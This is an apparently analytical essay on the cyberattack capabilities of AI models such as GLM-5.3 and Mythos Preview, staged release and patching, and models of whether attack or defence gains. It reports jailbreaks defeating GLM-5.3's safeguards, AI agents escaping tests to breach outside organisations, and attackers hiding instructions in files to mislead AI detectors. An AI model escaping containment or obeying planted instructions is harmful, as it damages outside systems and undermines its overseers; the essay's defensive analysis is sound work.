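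Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 the way an attacker might. In one experiment, it found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. That took less than an hour of a researcher's attention over a day. In another experiment, a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two publicly known flaws. That took 20 minutes of a person's time, eight hours of model time and $20.40 in usage fees.

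GLM-5.3 refuses openly malicious requests, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude. According to Kumari, several developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days.

### Does anyone besides Anthropic think so?

Anthropic competes with Z.ai for customers, so it has a commercial interest in making GLM-5.3, a cheap and freely available rival, look dangerous. It also argues that governments should test future models like GLM-5.3 for safety. But it has less reason to admit that GLM-5.3 nearly equals its own restricted model, and other testers have found much the same.

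In an assessment published on 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American models, including those available only to vetted users. This estimate fits Anthropic's result well, because four months before late August is late April, though an American agency may not be neutral about a Chinese company. In Japan, a government-backed AI safety institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This confirms that Z.ai's model improved greatly on its predecessor, but it doesn't confirm that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview.

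GLM-5.3 looks weaker when it has to carry out a whole attack. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. A criminal group that can do the other stages itself may not need a model that does everything, so the exploit test is probably the better guide to how much GLM-5.3 would help it.

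Irregular also found a reason to distrust a common test of flaw-finding, in which researchers plant a flaw in well-known open-source code and ask a model to find it. GLM-5.3 had memorised much of this code, and this contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). A model that remembers the original code can spot the change without understanding it. Remembering the original doesn't expose flaws that were already in it, such as those GLM-5.3 found in the browser engine. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so memorisation may not distort comparisons between models very much.

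### Four months, or seven

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose parameters are private. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* it put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to 10 for most of 2025. It tested two models that came out before GLM-5.3:

| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Test | Gap |
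|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Simulated attacks on networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Anthropic's exploit test | Under 5 months |

CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. The seven-month figure comes from longer tests, in which a model must carry out an entire attack. One test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on this test than a model released seven months earlier. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks and nobody was defending them.

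AISI warned that the gap might change after the unusually large advances of April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out. Open-weight models might have taken longer to match those advances. Judging by GLM-5.3, they did not, at least for writing exploits. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, and all its gains come from further training. So a developer with a good base model can catch up within a couple of months without building a bigger one.

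If defenders' progress follows the model described above, gaps of this length would protect only some of the machines:

| Head start | Chance that a given machine has the fix for a given flaw |
|---|---|
| 87 days, the sum of the typical times | 37% |
| 4 months, CAISI's estimate | 57% |
| About 140 days, from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 | 66% |
| 7 months, the top of AISI's range | 87% |

The original partners had Mythos Preview for 140 days before anyone could download GLM-5.3. That is well over the 87 days the simple test requires, but short of the 151 days needed if organisations are slow to patch flaws that nobody has attacked. Most partners had much less time, since the 150 that Anthropic invited in June had under three months. If the government had first kept the model to itself for 30 days, as Order 14409 permits, the original partners would have had 110 days, and the chance of protection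 would have fallen from 66% to about 51%.

### Defenders outside the programme

Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told SC Media that everyone without access is "still outside the club". Most of them are no worse off than before. An office that uses only Microsoft and Google software doesn't need a restricted model, since those companies can find the flaws and send it the patches. The organisations that lose most are those whose software nobody in the programme examines, including small software makers and hospitals with custom software.

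A longer delay doesn't help these organisations. Suppose a new model could find 1,000 serious flaws, 600 of them in software that the chosen partners maintain. If the partners fix all 600, the other 400 will still be there for attackers to find when they get an equally capable model, whether the delay lasted three months or a year. The developer could reduce the 400 by giving more people early access, or by having partners search other people's software and report what they find. Anthropic does some of this searching itself by scanning open-source projects, though many of the projects' maintainers can't keep up with the reports.

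Giving more people early access to a model raises the risk of a leak. Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam told SC Media that a larger programme would be harder to control and would do more damage if its controls failed. Partners normally use a model on its developer's servers, so a careless partner would probably expose its login details rather than the model itself, and the developer could cut off the account. If someone stole the model's parameters, the developer could not get them back. It might not notice the theft, and would then keep withholding the model from the public while the thief used it.

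### Who decides?

Restricted access gives a few companies and officials the power to decide whose software gets checked first. Glasswing's first partners included CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and other companies that sell security, which could gain an advantage over competitors that weren't invited. Governments can also withdraw access. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreigners from using Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended it worldwide, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. A company that relied on the model to check its code lost access because of a political decision, even if it had followed the rules.

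The NSA's role raises a different worry, because the agency defends American systems but also looks for flaws to use against foreign ones. WannaCry spread with an exploit stolen from the NSA. Order 14409 does not require the government to report the flaws it finds during its 30 days, though the terms of access could. If the government keeps some of them secret for its own use, the delay will have helped an attacker, though most Americans may prefer the US government to other attackers.

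Withholding a model from the public also does not prevent accidents at the company that built it. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions several cases in which AI agents escaped from tests and hacked into outside systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests. Developers would have to run such tests whatever the release date, but a delay may encourage them to use the model more internally. They need to contain it as strictly as if attackers were trying to steal it.

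### One delay after another

Defenders who finish with one model soon have to start again with the next. Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, Mythos 5 on 9 June and Astra on 3 September. If defenders had needed 87 days for each, the three periods would have overlapped, running from 7 April to late November.

Repeated delays would be tolerable if each new model found only a few flaws the last one had missed. A large advance like Mythos Preview gives defenders a lot of new work, but a small improvement may not justify any delay. A developer can test how large the improvement is before release by running the new model on code its predecessor has already searched thoroughly. If the new model finds few serious new flaws there and is not much better at writing exploits, withholding it would achieve little.

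OpenAI and Anthropic require registration indefinitely for access to their strongest hacking capabilities. This avoids a series of separate delays and the need to set a release date, but people who can't or won't register may never get these capabilities from them. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks and then released it to everyone, which gave outsiders equal access but left almost no time to patch. Two weeks may be enough to check a model's safeguards, but even the optimistic version of the head-start test requires twelve weeks.

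### The case for releasing early

Z.ai defended its choice by arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have these tools too, instead of a few companies controlling them, Baptista and Chen report for Reuters. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai also says it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. That is Z.ai's own count, and curl's experience suggests maintainers would consider many of these flaws minor. But even if only one in ten is dangerous, Z.ai has found more than 240 flaws worth fixing.

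Open-weight models also have practical advantages. A bank that can't send its source code to another company can search it on its own computers, and no government or developer can switch the model off. Open-weight models are cheaper, too. AISI estimated that tasks GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on the tasks it shared with Opus 4.5, which cost $12.50. A volunteer project with no budget may be able to search its code only if the model is cheap enough.

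Giving many code owners a good model may do more for defence than giving a few experts a better one. The best evidence for broad access is that Anthropic's business customers patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks with an ordinary public model. A programme with 200 partners would have excluded most such businesses.

Withholding a model also achieves less if its capability isn't scarce. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without a model like Mythos. AISLE, a company that sells a service for finding such flaws, claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests. If these claims are right, restricting Mythos Preview kept little from skilled attackers or defenders and mattered mainly to less skilled people on both sides.

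These arguments are strong for models only slightly better than what everyone already has. They are weaker for a model like Mythos Preview, because more searching by defenders mostly adds to the backlog of unfixed flaws, while an attacker can use a new flaw at once. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in October, Moody's analysts thought restricted access and high computing costs were limiting large attacks by AI agents, but expected these barriers to be temporary.

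Withholding a model for too long is also easier to correct than releasing it too early, because a developer can end a delay at any time but can't take back published parameters. This favours a short delay when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. It doesn't justify an indefinite one, because software owners without access can't use the model to check their code in the meantime.

### A date or a condition

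The simplest rule is a fixed delay, which everyone can plan for and nobody can prolong by patching slowly. But its length can easily have little to do with how long patching takes. An earlier draft of Order 14409 gave the government 90 days of early access, and Trump refused to sign it because of concerns about stifling AI innovation. Less than two weeks later he signed a version with 30 days, the only substantive change, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

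A developer could instead release the model once, say, 90% of machines have patches for the serious flaws it found. Defenders would get more time when they need it, and the public would not wait longer than necessary. Faster patching would also bring the release forward, giving software makers and their customers a reason to hurry.

This rule can easily produce a very long delay. If the number of unpatched machines halves every 43 days, patching 90% of them takes about 143 days. Finding and fixing the flaws takes 44 days before that, so a developer that started on 7 April would have released the model on about 11 October. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 from late August, so for the last six weeks the developer would have been withholding capabilities from defenders that attackers already had.

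Measuring the share is difficult as well. Microsoft and Google can count how many of their users have installed an update, but nobody can do this reliably for Linux servers or home routers. Some devices will never get a patch, so a rule that included them might never allow a release. The model also keeps finding new flaws, each of which starts at 0% patched. Some of those reporting the figures would also have a stake in the result, because partners with exclusive access gain from a delay, while the developer may be losing sales.

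A combination would avoid the worst of these problems. The developer could name a short list of widely used products in advance, such as the main browsers and operating systems, and count only serious flaws found in the first 30 days. It would release the model when 90% of the machines running those products were patched, or when an independent tester found that an open-weight model had caught up, whichever came first. If open-weight models stayed as far behind as they are now, the delay would last at most about four or five months.

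Anthropic makes public release depend on its safeguards, not on a date or on how much has been patched. If the safeguards reliably stop attackers from using a model's hacking skills, the company can release the model before anyone has patched anything. Progress on patching then matters to the release decision only as insurance in case the safeguards fail. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so its developer has much more reason to wait for the patches.

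## Whether defence can keep pace with attack

Withholding a model only delays the point at which attackers and defenders have equally good ones. Security specialists disagree about who benefits after that. Some expect attackers to gain a permanent advantage, some expect defenders to, and others expect a dangerous period followed by safer software.

### Three views of who gains

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla recounts the security researcher Ross Anderson's argument that a program with many hard-to-find flaws favours the attacker, because finding one flaw is easier than finding them all. Suppose defenders have fixed 90% of a program's flaws, and an attacker independently finds 20 of the original flaws. The chance that at least one of the 20 is still unfixed is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If defenders have fixed 99%, the chance is still 18%.

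Attackers also have less to test. In the Georgetown University study *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) point out that administrators hesitate to install patches because an unreliable patch can be as bad as an attack. An attacker whose exploit crashes one server can try another. Lohn and Jackson therefore expect attackers to gain even if AI speeds up the writing of patches and exploits equally. This advantage comes from slow installation, so it would shrink if organisations installed patches faster.

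Mozilla has made the most confident case for defenders, based on its use of Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in Firefox. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Mozilla explains in *The zero-days are numbered* that it used to have no expectation of eliminating exploits, so it tried to make them too expensive for all but attackers with practically unlimited budgets. Automated tools missed many flaws that an expert could find by reading the code, and there were too few experts to read all of it. An attacker could spend months looking for one flaw in a part that nobody had checked. If a model can find everything an expert can, the defender can afford to check every part, and the attacker's search is much less likely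 to succeed.

Mozilla says it has found no kind of flaw that humans can find but the model can't. It adds that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw the model did. It doubts that future models will discover kinds of flaw beyond human understanding, because people designed Firefox so that they could reason about it in parts. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout predicts the opposite, warning in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* of attacks "no human adversary would have designed". Mozilla's experience can't settle this, since it shows only what one model found in one program. If Ferguson is right, each better model could expose a new set of flaws just as defenders finished fixing the last.

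In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay on Schneier on Security that is deliberately optimistic about AI's progress, the security writer Bruce Schneier thinks new software will favour defenders, because developers can find and fix flaws before releasing it. He expects attackers to concentrate on old software and on devices that nobody can update. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly predicts that defence will gain in the long run, but that slow patching and old systems will leave people "acutely vulnerable for a while".

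Money and staff affect how long that period lasts. Mozilla advises other teams to drop all other work to fix flaws, which a hospital or a volunteer project can rarely do. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla has far more resources than many open-source projects.

### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. In their model, a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of zero-days is

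*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender missed. If the program has 100 flaws and both sides find equally many, the attacker gets:

| Flaws that each side finds | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides search harder for flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because two small random samples seldom overlap. Once each side finds more than half the flaws, further searching helps the defender, who leaves fewer for the attacker to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall does little good if the enemy can go round it, so the second half is worth far more than the first.

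The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use the same AI system, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that this overlap would favour the defender. They concluded that automated discovery might help either side in the short run. In the long run, they thought it would decisively favour defence if defenders could find most flaws faster than developers introduced new ones.

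In early 2026, Firefox seems to have been in the first half of the table. Opus 4.6 found only 22 flaws in it before Mythos Preview found the 271. If the two searches covered similar code, Opus 4.6 found at most 8% of the flaws in that code.

The model also assumes that a flaw becomes worthless to the attacker once the defender finds it. That makes sense for zero-days, the only flaws it counts. But the attacker can still use the flaw as an n-day on unpatched machines, and the patch may have revealed it. Machines can therefore remain vulnerable after defenders have found every flaw, and the search may even give attackers more flaws to exploit for a while.

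### Are flaws few or practically endless?

Mozilla's argument depends on the supply of flaws running out. Rescorla looked for signs of this in a public database of flaws disclosed between 1997 and 2002. If researchers were using up the supply, they should have found fewer flaws in a given version of a program as it aged. He found no statistically significant decline for most of the groups he examined. His data were compatible with no depletion at all and, at the most favourable reading, with the supply halving about every two and a half years.

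He concluded that if the supply of flaws is practically endless, an attacker will probably never find the particular one a researcher has just reported. Publishing it would then create new attacks on unpatched machines and prevent hardly any. On this view, a project like Glasswing could do more harm than good.

The supply of security flaws is certainly large. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology-policy blog that discussed Rescorla's work, offered a rule of thumb that typical released code has one serious security flaw per 3,000 lines. At that rate, a product with 30 million lines would have 10,000.

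In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter challenged Rescorla with more precise data on a single system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They traced each of 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years to the version that introduced it, and found that 87 were already there when the study began. Researchers reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period but only 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. Half of the 87 took at least 2.6 years to come to light. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that researchers had found about 68% of the old flaws, which would leave roughly 40 undiscovered.

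*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. It also found that both became more secure with age, but that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

So flaws do run out in some programs, though slowly. Estimates of how many remain are much less reliable, because they depend on who is looking and with what tools. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they could not measure how much effort went into searching. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed about as many flaws in Firefox as in the previous 14 months combined, including one that was 20 years old, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Extrapolating from the earlier average of 30 a month would have badly underestimated how many could be found.

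Lohn and Jackson's work helps explain why the tools matter so much. They describe the rate at which a searcher finds flaws as

*c* × *t*^(−*α*)

where *t* is the time spent searching, *c* sets the initial rate and *α* sets how fast the rate falls. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to make it crash, has an *α* of about 3. Groups of human researchers have an *α* of about 0.4. Suppose each finds flaws at a rate of 100 a month at the end of the first month. Fuzzing will then find only about 50 more, however long it runs. The humans will find about 500 more by month 10 and 2,500 by month 100. When *α* is below 1, the formula never reaches a limit.

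Lohn and Jackson concluded that faster tools would help defenders, who could find every flaw the tools could find before releasing the software. They feared that more creative tools, which keep finding new flaws as humans do, might cause more harm than good. Mozilla welcomes Mythos Preview for this creativity. The disagreement is partly about time. A program has a finite number of lines, so its flaws must eventually run out, but administrators could face twenty years of monthly emergencies first. The outcome also depends on whether defenders can fix the flaws and install the fixes, which Mozilla can mostly do for Firefox.

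### An illustration: the stock of undiscovered flaws

A small model can combine these arguments. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Let *V* be the number of undiscovered flaws in a widely used product. Developers add *b* new ones a year. Attackers find each remaining flaw at a rate of *a* a year and defenders at a rate of *d*. Once either side finds a flaw, it leaves the stock, so the stock changes each year by

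*b* − (*a* + *d*) × *V*

It stops changing when *V* = *b*/(*a* + *d*). Attackers are then the first to find *aV* flaws a year, which equals

*ab*/(*a* + *d*)

With *b* = 120, *a* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.25, the stock is 400. Each year, attackers are the first to find 20 flaws and defenders are the first to find 100.

Now suppose AI makes both sides ten times as fast. Attackers immediately begin finding 200 flaws a year and defenders 1,000. Developers add only 120 a year, so the stock of flaws shrinks until it reaches 40. Attackers are then searching ten times as fast through a tenth as many flaws, so they are back to finding 20 a year. Half of the increase in the attackers' rate disappears after about 12 weeks, and after a year the rate has fallen to 29 a year.

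If AI multiplies both rates by *k*, the total number of extra flaws that attackers find first during the surge is

*ab*/(*a* + *d*)² × (1 − 1/*k*)

For *k* = 10 this is 60, or three years' normal supply for attackers, and for *k* = 100 it is only 66. Faster search makes the surge shorter and more intense, but the old stock limits its total size.

Other assumptions change the result:

| What changes | Attackers' peak rate, flaws a year | Attackers' long-run rate |
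|---|---|---|
| Both sides become ten times as fast | 200 | 20 |
| The same, but defenders start 140 days earlier | 90 | 20 |
| Only attackers become ten times as fast | 200 | 80 |
| Both become ten times as fast and *b* triples | 200 | 60 |

A head start as long as the one Glasswing's first partners had over GLM-5.3 users cuts the peak by more than half but makes no difference in the long run. Attackers gain permanently if they speed up more than defenders do, or if developers add flaws faster.

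AI could well raise *b*. Schneier writes that programs written by AI are generally full of vulnerabilities, partly because the people requesting them don't understand security. Mozilla warns in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to follow, and that flaws could then grow more complex at least as fast as tools improve at finding them. A smaller stock of flaws doesn't prove that a product has become safer. In the last row of the table, the stock falls from 400 to 120, yet attackers find three times as many flaws a year as they used to.

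Some new flaws are less useful to attackers than others, though. Schneier expects people to use AI to write more programs for a single user or company. An attacker usually can't get a copy of such a program to study, and an exploit for it would work on few other machines.

The model also treats every flaw as equally easy to find, which makes its predictions about repeated advances too optimistic. Under that assumption, if both sides became ten times as fast again, the stock would fall from 40 to 4 and attackers would get only six extra flaws. But when Mozilla moved from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, it found far more flaws. Real programs evidently contain flaws that a weaker AI model has almost no chance of finding. Each large advance can therefore start another surge until AI models can find nearly every flaw, if they ever can.

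### What uninstalled patches do to the model

In the analysis so far, a flaw stops mattering when defenders find it. Suppose instead that maintainers publish a patch as soon as defenders find each flaw, and the share of machines without that patch then halves every 43 days. Before AI, the average machine would have about 17 unpatched flaws at any time. If discovery becomes ten times as fast, that number rises to about 93 after 12 weeks and then slowly falls. Attackers could exploit many of those flaws without finding any themselves. One monthly update may contain dozens of these patches, which makes them easier to install but doesn't reduce the danger to machines still waiting for the update.

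A device that never gets patches is worse off, because patches for newer products can reveal its flaws. Suppose it shares 400 undiscovered flaws with a newer product that its maker still supports. Defenders searching the newer product would find and publish about 86 of them in a year at the old speed, and about 317 at ten times that speed.

Lohn and Jackson found that installation was the main bottleneck even before language models could write exploits. They fitted their model to historical data, in which half of all machines had patches for only half of all flaws after 100 days. They estimated that installing patches five times as fast would reduce the number of exposed computers on day 100 by "400 percent". A reduction can't exceed 100%, so they presumably mean that exposure would otherwise be five times as high. Writing patches instantly would reduce exposure on that day by only about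 20%.

Lohn and Jackson also estimated that if both exploits and patches appeared instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than in 2022. Anthropic's and Miggo's tests suggest that exploit-writing is approaching this speed for some flaws. Patch-writing is still slower, at least in open-source projects, but Lohn and Jackson's estimate implies that making it as fast as exploit-writing would leave most of the problem unsolved.

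### Simulated attacks without defenders

ITPro reports that Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two. No earlier model had completed it. Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better, and GPT-6 Astra's later success in Irregular's tests suggests that both results are now out of date.

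These results show that models can increasingly complete an attack without a person choosing each step. But nobody was defending the institute's network, so the results don't show how often a model would succeed against a company that was monitoring its systems. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who would stop the attack. The model would complete all 32 unnoticed only 19% of the time, and a 30% success rate would fall to about 6%. With a 1% chance of an alert at each step, it would fall only to about 22%.

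A 6% success rate may be enough for a criminal who doesn't care which company they hack, since attacking 100 companies would produce about six successes. The PaperCut attacker, for example, gained control of the whole network at only 12 of 395 organisations. A 94% chance of failure matters much more to a spy who wants one particular company's secrets.

### What breaches and losses can show so far

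Under both the first and third views, attacks rise at first, so data from 2026 can do little to show which is right. The difference is whether attacks later fall. The available counts do show a rise. At the rate Google saw from January to August, attackers would exploit about two-thirds more flaws in 2026 than in 2025. Verizon's latest data breach report found that exploiting a flaw had overtaken stolen passwords and other credentials as the most common way into a victim's network, according to ITPro. But Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery of flaws, and the ranking may have changed because attackers used stolen credentials less often.

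Zero-days rose more slowly, by less than half, whereas the stock model with *k* = 10 predicts a tenfold rise. Attackers may have hidden some of their zero-days, or access restrictions may have kept them from using the best AI models. They may also have had little need for more zero-days because n-days worked on so many machines. The growth in n-days is consistent with attackers' advantage coming mainly from slow patching.

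Evidence that attackers are automating their work is stronger than evidence of how much damage this has done. On 16 November, Google's threat researchers described a server on which an attacker had set up several AI agents to compare code before and after patches, prepare exploits and carry out attacks without a person approving each one. The server also held data stolen from victims. But according to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window*, Google didn't show that all the exploits worked or that the agents had carried out each break-in by themselves.

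Total losses would be a better measure than counts of flaws, but a few large incidents can dominate a year's total, and some have nothing to do with AI. The attack on French supermarkets' refrigeration controllers was larger than early reports suggested, affecting about 700 shops according to a Unit 42 estimate cited by Eurasia Review. Another wave in early November affected more than 100 sites in at least ten other European countries. There is no public evidence that AI agents carried out either wave. If losses for 2026 turn out to be high, analysts will therefore need to examine individual cases to determine how much AI contributed.

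### Can AI catch what patches miss?

Defenders can also use AI to detect attacks. Schneier imagines systems that monitor all traffic entering a network and block an attack before it reaches software that nobody can patch. This would help most where Mozilla's approach fails.

Lohn and Jackson calculated the possible benefit for phishing, in which an attacker emails people to trick them into giving access. If the attacker sends *n* messages, the chance of fooling at least one person before anyone raises the alarm is

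(1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*) × (1 − *r*)^*n*

Here *c* is the chance that a recipient falls for a message, and *r* is the chance that a message alerts the defenders. With ordinary messages, the attacker's best chance of success was 28%, from sending 26 messages. If AI made the messages ten times as persuasive, that chance rose to 84%, from sending nine. (The alert rates printed for this case would give 77%, so one of them is probably a misprint.) When Lohn and Jackson also assumed software could spot a quarter of the messages, the attacker's best chance fell back to 28%, from sending only two.

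A detector that misses three-quarters of malicious messages could cancel out a tenfold improvement in writing them, because the attacker has to avoid detection every time. This reverses Anderson's argument that an attacker needs only one opening. The same applies to an AI agent that makes hundreds of noisy attempts on a network. But this result is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that one alert lets the defenders find and remove every other message in the campaign.

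False alarms make detection harder. Suppose a company's computers record 10 million events a day and 10 of them belong to an attack. A detector that catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000 will raise about 10,000 alarms a day, of which about 10 are real. AI could help by investigating each alarm before a person sees it, but then the company depends on the AI not dismissing the real ones.

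Attackers can also try to manipulate the AI, for instance by hiding instructions in a file so that a model inspecting it classifies it as harmless. Schneier doubts that anyone will ever fully solve this problem. For now, AI detection adds a useful layer of protection but does not justify delaying a patch.

### Where each view fits

Mozilla's optimism fits cloud services best. Their operators can search their private code for flaws and fix them on their own servers without giving attackers a patch to compare. They can therefore remove a flaw almost as soon as they find it, as the stock model assumes. But they still rely on shared open-source software such as Linux, whose fixes attackers can read. Schneier expects attackers who run out of flaws to steal passwords and trick employees instead, so safer code won't end break-ins.

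Browsers, phones and home computers that update themselves fit the third view. Their makers can afford to search the code, and most of their users will get the fixes without doing anything. But users stay exposed while a fix waits for a release or a restart, and the surge in discoveries leaves more fixes waiting at once. Phones that depend on several companies for each patch will take longer to become safe than browsers. If new code adds few flaws, devices that get regular updates should eventually be safer than they were before AI.

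For ordinary organisations that run their own servers, whether defence can keep pace depends on their resources. Daniel Bechenea of the security company Pentest-Tools told ITPro that vendors' improved ability to find flaws does not help their customers deploy patches faster. An organisation with spare staff, a list of its software and a second system for testing can get through the surge and benefit from the safer products that follow. Schneier suggests that AI could speed up patching by testing patches on a simulated copy of a customer's system. A small water company may have neither such a copy nor anyone to act on the results, so attackers could keep their advantage over it for many years. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about such "trailing-edge" organisations.

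Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that on 22 June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on company boards to act within months, not years. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the US government provide money, expertise and open-source tools to organisations such as municipal water systems and electric utilities. This would address the shortage of people to do the work more directly than a shorter deadline.

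Embedded systems fit the first view. Schneier notes that their software tends to be of lower quality and often has no security team to update it. Attackers can use AI to search it for flaws, which the owners usually can't fix even if they find them. Defence gains its long-run advantage only when someone replaces these devices with ones that get patches, which may take decades in a factory. Until then, owners can still isolate them.

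Most organisations have more than one kind of machine. A hospital may keep its email in the cloud, use self-updating laptops, run its own patient database and own a scanner that only the vendor can patch. Email and laptops may become much safer while the scanner becomes easier to attack. The hospital's overall security may then depend more on whether the scanner and the patient database are on separate networks than on how many flaws AI has removed from its laptops.
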